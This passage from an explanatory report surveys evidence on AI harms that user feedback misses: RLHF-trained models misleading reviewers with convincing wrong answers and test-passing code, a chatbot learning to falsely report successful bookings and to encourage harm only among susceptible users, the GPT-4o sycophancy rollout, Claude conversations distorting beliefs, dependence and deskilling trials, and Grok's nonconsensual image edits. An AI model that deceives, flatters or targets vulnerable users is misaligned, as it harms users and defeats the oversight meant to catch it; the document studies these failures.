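| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59, then 35 |
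| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70, then 52 |

A developer that counted only the errors people caught would have concluded that the question-answering models had improved by two-fifths or more.

Reviewers used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. Instead, the trained question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests that reviewers tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward and not in reinforcement learning itself.

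The reward for programs was crude because it depended only on two easy tests. But its correlation with a reviewer's verdict (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts (0.63). The time limits matter more, because reviewers with an hour for each program would have caught more errors. However, most people who rate a chatbot's answer spend far less than ten minutes on it.

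Users tell a model more about themselves than paid reviewers do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what a model could learn from this information. They trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor feedback when told about the error and could not see the tool, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

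Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from what it knew about each user. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

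User feedback would be a poor way to find this fault, because the only people affected give it a thumbs-up. Random audits might not do much better. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations were of this kind (an invented figure) and 2% of those involved susceptible users, the fault would appear in one conversation in 5,000. An expert reading 300 random conversations would have about a 6% chance of seeing it.

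The remedies Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

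The users were simulated, and the researchers had usually described the susceptible ones to the model as gullible or dependent, though the result held without that hint. The experiment shows that training on user feedback can teach a model to target susceptible users. It doesn't measure how often this happens in real products, where developers combine user feedback with many other rewards. Later evidence from real users shows a less extreme version of the same problem.

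### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

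Before release, the new model did well on offline evaluations (tests on prepared sets of prompts), and the users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concern was more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against favourable numbers, and it decided to launch.

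The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

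People can cite this episode for or against learning from deployment. Users' ratings helped cause the fault, and their approval in the A/B test then outweighed the testers' doubts. But no internal test had identified the fault, and real-world use exposed it within three days. OpenAI calls the launch the wrong decision, but also says that real-world use helps it spot problems its own tests miss.

Both readings can be true because they concern different kinds of feedback. The A/B test produced ratings averaged across users, whereas a public release also brings written complaints and shared examples. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching that weekend, but does not say whether the thumbs ratings ever became unfavorable. It may have learned of the fault from people's descriptions while the average rating still looked fine.

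The update was also unusually visible. A milder version might have taken the user's side a little more often, in measured language. It would still have done well in the A/B test, but it would have worried the expert testers less and given users nothing strange enough to share, so it is hard to see what would have triggered a rollback.

Some evidence suggests that milder sycophancy did pass unnoticed in this way. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the flattering replies to imagined disputes came from a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, months before the faulty update, without any instruction to flatter. These replies had the largest effects in the study. However, the researchers chose four disputes in which that version sided with someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the replies do not show how common the behaviour was.

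### What people rate highly in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They rated conversations from none to severe for disempowerment potential, meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what someone went on to believe or do. Confirming a delusion about a government plot, for example, counted as severe potential for reality distortion.

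The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but this is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Anthropic's summary of the paper gives severe rates of about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild forms were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and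 lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

Claude most often distorted users' picture of reality by agreeing with what they already believed, and less often by fabricating information. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users returned with more elaborate suspicions.

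To see how people rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues took a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. It also held across subjects, so the difference isn't simply due to people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

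The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had really happened. Ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but fell well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or judgements. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

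Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice naturally rate it badly. They recognised distorted beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are also praise. But a developer reading feedback has the same difficulty, because a user who regrets sending a message has a reason to complain, while one who has come to believe that colleagues are spying on them may be grateful for the help.

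Sharma and colleagues note that the same users might have rated a better answer even higher. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up could have been for some other part of it. The researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed regret that users expressed later or never told Claude about. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who do not. The results are still strong evidence against expecting users to object to this kind of harm when they encounter it.

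Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the bias carries over into a preference model, the kind of model that scores answers during training. They wrote 3,600 conversations designed to tempt a model into giving distorting answers and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers for each. The researchers picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large groups, which imitates increasingly strong training. If the preference model favoured distorting answers, their share among the selected answers would rise with group size.

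The share hardly changed, so training against this preference model would probably leave the behaviour about as common as before. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, perhaps because the developers had trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The prompts were artificial, and the model that sorted the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers that seemed the same, which could have hidden a modest effect.

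### What developers have tried

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. These changes address the mistake it made in April, when it let users' approval override other evidence. But a test finds only the kind of sycophancy it covers. Testing whether a model agrees with false statements would miss the advice about the sister, since nothing in that answer has to be false. And in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the standard tests missed a model that misbehaved only with susceptible users.

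Asking for ratings later is another possible remedy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but the announcement gave no results. The pattern in Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggests that someone who sent a message and regretted it would probably give a lower rating two weeks later, while someone who adopted a false belief might rate the conversation just as highly as before. The user who quarrelled with a sister might or might not give a lower rating, because flattery leaves people more convinced that they were right.

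A developer can also look for the failure in its conversation logs instead of relying on user ratings. Sharma and colleagues used a privacy-preserving method to do this. One model rates the conversations and writes short descriptions of them, a program groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Researchers read the summaries and counts without opening anyone's conversation. Unlike user ratings, this method can flag an answer that the user loved. The developer still has to decide what to look for, and the rating model's errors affect the results.

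Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how such an analysis can lead to a fix. The company randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found about 38,000 in which users wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, including 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Because relationship questions were much more common than spirituality questions, they accounted for about a third of all sycophantic conversations.

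Anthropic then looked at what triggered the sycophancy. Users argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not. The company wrote artificial relationship conversations containing the same kinds of pressure. During training, Claude answered each one twice, and another copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written principles, without considering user approval.

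To check the result, Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. The conversations came from people who had pressed the feedback button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. User feedback was therefore still a useful source of examples, even though Anthropic relied on its own graders to decide which answers were bad.

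Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training. If some of the test conversations were ones in which Opus 4.6 had failed, that selection would also make the model look worse than it was. A test made of past failures cannot show whether sycophancy has moved to situations that the graders do not recognise. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, for example, lying gave way to subtler persuasion.

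Sycophancy has probably fallen in Claude, and Anthropic says rates have declined across generations of its models, though not to zero. But the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain the rise, because the rate also went up within those subjects. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude and ask it for verdicts. Anthropic expects that reducing sycophancy will not be enough to solve this, since many of these users ask the model to decide for them and accept what it says.

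All of this evidence on trends comes from one company measuring its own models, mostly with other versions of the same model as graders. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several developers, but those models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers published their test questions, so outsiders could repeat the comparison on newer models without any company's logs or ratings.

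## Slow effects on belief, skill and dependence

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to plan every essay for two years. Each plan is good, and the student is rightly pleased with it. By the end they may struggle to plan an essay alone, but no single conversation caused this, so there is no obvious one to give a thumbs-down. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls such effects interaction harms. Every answer can pass a safety test while months of use change how somebody makes decisions or whom they rely on.

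People also get used to gradual changes. Someone who sees friends slightly less often each month compares this month with last month rather than with two years ago. If they notice the change, a new job or a break-up explains it at least as well as their chatbot use does. Researchers could compare users with non-users, but the two groups differ in many other ways, and non-users are becoming rare.

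### The Vioxx precedent

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. Once a drug is on sale, they rely largely on voluntary reports from doctors and patients. These reports work well when the harm is unusual and follows soon after the dose. A patient whose throat swells minutes after a first tablet suspects the tablet. Doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects partly because the defects were otherwise rare. But heart attacks are common in older people, so when a 74-year-old with arthritis has one, few doctors would suspect the painkiller.

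The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) caused harm of this second kind. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it after a randomised trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. The trial was testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel.

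Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply the two figures to get a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That is probably too high, because many people took Vioxx only briefly, and in the researchers' own data the risk rose only after three months of continuous use. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues published an earlier estimate in *The Lancet* in 2005 of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even the lower figure is very large, yet five years of voluntary reports failed to establish the harm.

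Under-reporting was part of the reason. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite estimates that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions. But better reporting habits would not have solved the problem, because a doctor who does not suspect the drug would not know to report it.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues found evidence of the risk in the ordinary records of British general practitioners. They identified patients who had taken Vioxx and later had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and compared each patient's prescriptions in the three months before the event with that patient's earlier prescriptions. By this method, the risk was 83% higher during use, and a clear signal would have appeared within two years of the drug's launch. A second method, which compared these patients with similar ones who had no such event, put the increase at only 18% and needed three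 years to give a signal. Part of the gap may come from the drug's growing popularity, which made patients more likely to be taking it in the later period regardless of its effect on the heart.

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* also reports a strong association between Vioxx and heart attacks in European databases by the third quarter of 2000. *The Tell-Tale Heart* used only totals from two Boston hospitals, without checking which drugs patients had taken. It found that hospital stays for heart attacks were 18.5% higher while Vioxx and a related drug, celecoxib, were both on sale, and that the excess disappeared within a month of Vioxx's withdrawal.

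In all three studies, the researchers knew with hindsight which drug and which illness to examine, whereas a regulator screening thousands of such pairs would also get many false alarms. They also had data that nobody has for chatbots. A general practitioner's file contains both the prescription and the heart attack. An AI developer knows how much somebody uses its product, while that person's doctor, school or employer knows what has happened to them since, and nobody routinely combines the two.

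### A raised rate that no individual can see

Suppose that an outcome such as a first episode of severe depression affects 1% of people a year, and that using a chatbot raises this to 1.2% (both figures are invented). Among 100 million users, the chatbot would cause 200,000 extra cases a year, raising the total from 1 million to 1.2 million. Nobody could tell which cases it had caused, and an affected user who blamed it would be wrong five times out of six.

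A randomised experiment can detect the difference without knowing the cause of any one case. If the rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance. The required number depends heavily on how long the experiment runs:

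| Length of experiment | Cases per 100,000 people, without and with the effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 19 and 23 | 2.2 million |
| Three months | 250 and 300 | 172,000 |
| One year | 1,000 and 1,200 | 43,000 |

These figures assume that the effect starts at full strength on the first day. A harm that takes six months to develop would not appear in a one-week A/B test of any size.

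ChatGPT has enough users for any row of the table, but the developer would also have to learn who became depressed, which usage figures do not show. Academic researchers can ask people, but can afford to survey far fewer. Most of the trials below have between about 200 and 2,000 participants, so they measure questionnaire scores instead of counting serious outcomes. An average score can reveal a modest shift in a small group, but it is a poor guide to how many people came to serious harm.

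### Dependence and loneliness

OpenAI took part in one of the larger trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

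The first version of the paper reported small differences between these conditions after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because the voices led people to talk for longer. In the revised version, no assigned condition had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But people who are becoming lonelier for other reasons may also turn to a chatbot more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could not compare using it with not using it.

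Other trials have changed the chatbot's personality. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

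In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, participants grew more attached. Each week they reported more sadness when conversations ended, and more so with the warmer versions, although much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. A developer that tested these personalities only on single conversations would have overestimated how much people would keep liking the warmer ones and missed the growing attachment.

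Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they came to want the AI more while liking it less. If both trends were random, about a quarter of people would fall into this group, so the total is not informative. The difference between versions is more informative, with the warmer ones producing about one extra case for every 23 people. But a month of conversations with the warmer versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social contact compared with the colder ones.

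The most direct evidence on general use comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT daily, mostly for practical tasks. The study paid half of them to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages sent from other devices.

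Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. A drop of this size would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people face to face. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Mood, general well-being and working time did not change significantly.

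Several things make these results uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer the most attached users might have refused. The final survey reached 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the other, so the two sets of respondents may not have been comparable. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks later, even though by then ChatGPT use did not differ significantly between the groups among participants who shared their logs. That is hard to explain if AI use had been making people lonely, unless the new social habits lasted by themselves.

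If the effect is real, it is a good example of a harm that feedback would miss, because users are unlikely to complain that a chatbot gave them a recipe or to notice that they are four percentiles lonelier. The reduction was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which fits a gradual change, but Zhao and colleagues did not assign how long people had used it.

Several smaller or longer studies found little harm, and one found a benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat daily with a companion chatbot or play word games. After 21 days, the groups did not differ overall in loneliness or human relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and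 Perceptions* found that people felt no more dependent on chatbots after regular friendly conversations with one than after keeping a journal. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that severely lonely Chinese students who used the companion app Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months.

Studies lasting about a year have not used random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. There was a small indirect link, as early heavy users tended to remain heavy users, saw fewer people in person and felt worse. But the second survey measured later use, social contact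 and well-being together, so it cannot show which came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports on research that surveyed people every four months. Lonely people turned to chatbots and then became somewhat lonelier, but the pattern did not hold for a broader measure of social connection.

Together, the trials suggest small average effects that differ by product and by user. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, says that dependency has been documented in some subgroups, but that no one has yet measured how much these agents cause it across whole populations. A few people could be severely harmed even if the average effect is small, and these trials were too small to count such cases.

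### Skill

Developers collect data while people are using their product, so they can miss a loss of skill that appears when people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems, let a random group use GPT-5 for most of them, and then removed it without warning for the last three.

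The group with the AI solved more problems and skipped fewer while they had it. Without it, they solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for people who had never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment with 585 people, which screened everyone before the AI was available, the gap was smaller (71% against 77%). The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

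Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst. They solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints, although participants chose how to use the AI. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and payment did not depend on results. The experiment is better evidence of missed practice than of lost ability, since the comparison group had just worked through 11 more problems unaided. Over several years of school, missed practice could amount to lost ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which secondary-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm.

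The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they performed without it (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

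The study did not randomise the order of the two periods, so it does not prove that AI erodes doctors' skills, although many people have taken it as proof. The patients in the two periods differed in sex and in their use of sedation, and Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, still below the rate before the AI arrived. Either the doctors' skills had declined too much for the AI to make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

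A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a comparison planned in advance. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the inexperienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. After the AI was removed, the share was 36.3%. This was not significantly different from the starting share after adjusting for patients and procedures, so the trial showed no clear learning or loss of skill in this group.

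The benefits of having the AI on are better established. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it, though a trial at Zhou's own hospital found no improvement. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a gain in routine practice across more than 334,000 American colonoscopies. If the 8-point gain in the trials and the 6-point loss in Poland both applied to the same doctors, patients would still benefit on average as long as the AI was on in more than about 43% of procedures. A hospital could therefore be right to keep using it while periodically checking how its doctors do without it.

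### Belief

One conversation with an AI can change people's beliefs for months. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short discussion with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect had not faded two months later. This was a benefit because the AI was arguing for the truth, but persuasion can also mislead people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that the methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate.

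In both studies, the researchers had told the AI to persuade. A slow effect on belief would more likely come from a model that had not been told to persuade anyone, but there is much less evidence for this. Kirk and colleagues found that after four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions believed more strongly that AI systems in general are conscious and have feelings than people who had talked to the colder ones, by 4.9 points out of 100. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such difference a month later, so a test based on single conversations would have missed the change. Part of the 4.9-point gap may reflect the cold versions making people more sceptical.

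Another worry is that opinions will grow more alike if hundreds of millions of people put the same questions to a few similar models. This is plausible but still largely conjecture. An A/B test would be a poor way to check, because it compares averages. If people at both extremes moved towards the middle, the average opinion could stay the same. People in both groups would also be talking to much the same model. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential in conversations with Claude, which shows that some users risk adopting distorted beliefs, but not how many come to hold them over time.

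### What brought severe cases to attention

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

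The first two figures don't show that ChatGPT caused these problems. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts are common enough that any product with 800 million users will have many users who experience them, and some people may talk to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. As with heart attacks among Vioxx patients, judging the cause requires a comparison group. The figures do show how many vulnerable people a change in the model's behaviour can reach, though OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change considerably.

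User ratings do not seem to have made these harms a priority. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, each alleging that a chatbot had contributed to their child's death. By then, newspapers had described users who developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. On the day of the second lawsuit, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it published the October estimates and announced that tests for emotional reliance would become a standard part of its pre-release checks.

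OpenAI had already studied the subject in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, published in March 2025. The company ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Nobody outside the company can say how much its later changes were due to this work and how much to public pressure, but the timing suggests that the pressure mattered a good deal.

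The cases that reached the courts were extreme, and the families had transcripts that linked the harm to the product. Once OpenAI had identified the problem, it could work on a correction, and it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations. Slight increases in loneliness or loss of skill leave no comparable transcript, so lawsuits and newspapers are unlikely to reveal them.

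### Gradual disempowerment

Slow effects may also build up in institutions, where a survey of users would not find them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and spread ideas. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement can look sensible by itself, and a company or state that refuses it may lose to one that accepts it. Losses in one area could also weaken people's ability to resist in another, for example when economic power buys political influence.

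The main objection is that AI systems that really served their users would warn them about disempowerment and help them resist it. People would still have property and votes, and could use capable AI advisers to protect both. On this view, disempowerment would last only if the AI systems were misaligned after all or a few people controlled them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that good individual advice does not remove competitive pressure, just as a well-informed company may still have to automate because its rivals do.

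The argument is a forecast, and none of the trials above tests it. Users could stay satisfied even as the forecast came true, so evidence for or against it would have to come from figures such as labour's share of income, or how much governments depend on taxing wages.

### Holdout groups, follow-up and monitoring

The most reliable way to detect a slow effect is to keep a holdout group, a randomly chosen set of people who don't receive a product or change, and compare them over the long term with people who do. For example, a developer could withhold a feature that remembers past conversations from 50,000 consenting users for a year and survey both them and 50,000 users who have it. Because the groups would start out alike, a lasting difference in loneliness or well-being would be evidence of an effect, even if no user suspected one. The experiment would not detect harms from the rest of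 the product, because both groups would still be using it.

Withholding all chatbots from one group would let researchers answer a bigger question, but people in that group could switch to a competitor. If half of them switched in the earlier example, the measured difference would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1 percentage points, and a year-long trial would need about 178,000 people per group instead of 43,000. Their friends and colleagues would also still use AI, so the trial could not measure changes that affect everyone.

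Researchers who take AI away from existing users, as Zhao and colleagues did, don't need to find people who have never used it. But this method detects only the effects that reverse while the AI is gone. Two weeks may be enough for someone to start asking colleagues for help again, but not to rebuild a friendship or a skill that declined over two years. A deactivation study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that no slow harm has occurred.

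Follow-up studies without random assignment are cheaper and can last longer. But people drop out, as nearly two-thirds of the Character.AI users did, and those who were harmed may be more or less likely to answer. With users' consent, researchers could link usage records to medical or school records, which would leave fewer gaps and avoid relying on memory. This would come closest to the data that revealed the risk of Vioxx, but it would also combine two very private kinds of record.

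Developers can begin monitoring across conversations at once because they already have the logs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft paper by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), starts from the premise that psychological harm itself is not visible in a transcript. It looks instead for eight AI behaviors that could plausibly lead to such harm, such as claiming emotions, presenting itself as better than human company or asking the user to stay for the AI's sake. One such sentence may be harmless, but a user who gets them every day for months may be at risk. A simple classifier picks out suspicious answers, and a language model checks them. On one large set of real conversations, this avoided 97% of the calls to the more expensive language model.

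Averaged over the eight behaviours, the system found 76% of the instances in answers that a person had labelled, and 86% of its flags were correct. Most of its training data were artificial, and only one person did the labelling. Nobody has yet shown that people who receive more answers with these behaviours come to more harm. The list would also miss the effect that Zhao and colleagues reported, because a chatbot that supplies a recipe shows none of the eight behaviours. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using experiments on people to establish which behaviours cause harm, then building cheap automatic tests for those behaviours.

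Long holdouts are rare for practical reasons. Developers replace their models every few months, so by the time a year-long comparison ends, the product it tested may no longer exist. Keeping an old version running costs money, and withholding an improvement annoys customers. Finding harm also creates a legal problem for the company. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta stopped an internal project after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta said it had ended the work because the method was flawed. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the company had designed the study, held the data and decided whether to continue.

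## Harms to people who are not users

Non-users, meaning people affected by an AI system that somebody else is using, have no account with the company, no conversation to point to and no rating button. A student who slowly loses the ability to plan an essay by relying on a chatbot could at least complain to the company if they noticed the loss. When a non-user is harmed, the user may even be pleased with the output that caused the harm. For example, someone who asks an image generator to undress a photograph of a colleague and gets a convincing picture has good reason to give it a thumbs-up.

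Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the exchange that caused it. A developer's usual signals all come from users. An A/B test with a million users in each group would precisely measure how much they liked an image-editing feature, but it would provide no information about the people in the photographs.

Feedback about these harms can fail to reach the developer for different reasons. A woman depicted in a fake sexual image has to come across it before she can complain. She can often tell which product made it, but she then has to get a company she may have no dealings with to act. A job applicant whom an employer's software scores too low gets the same rejection as other rejected applicants and has no particular reason to suspect an error. Volunteers who read worthless AI-written bug reports notice the problem at once, but the burden is spread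 in small amounts across many people, and they can't tell from a report which company's chatbot wrote it.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images. The feature worked on other people's pictures without their permission or knowledge, according to Harrison Dupré's timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*. A user could reply to a photograph with a request, and the Grok account would post the result publicly. Within days, many users were asking it to undress women and girls. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and the requests multiplied.

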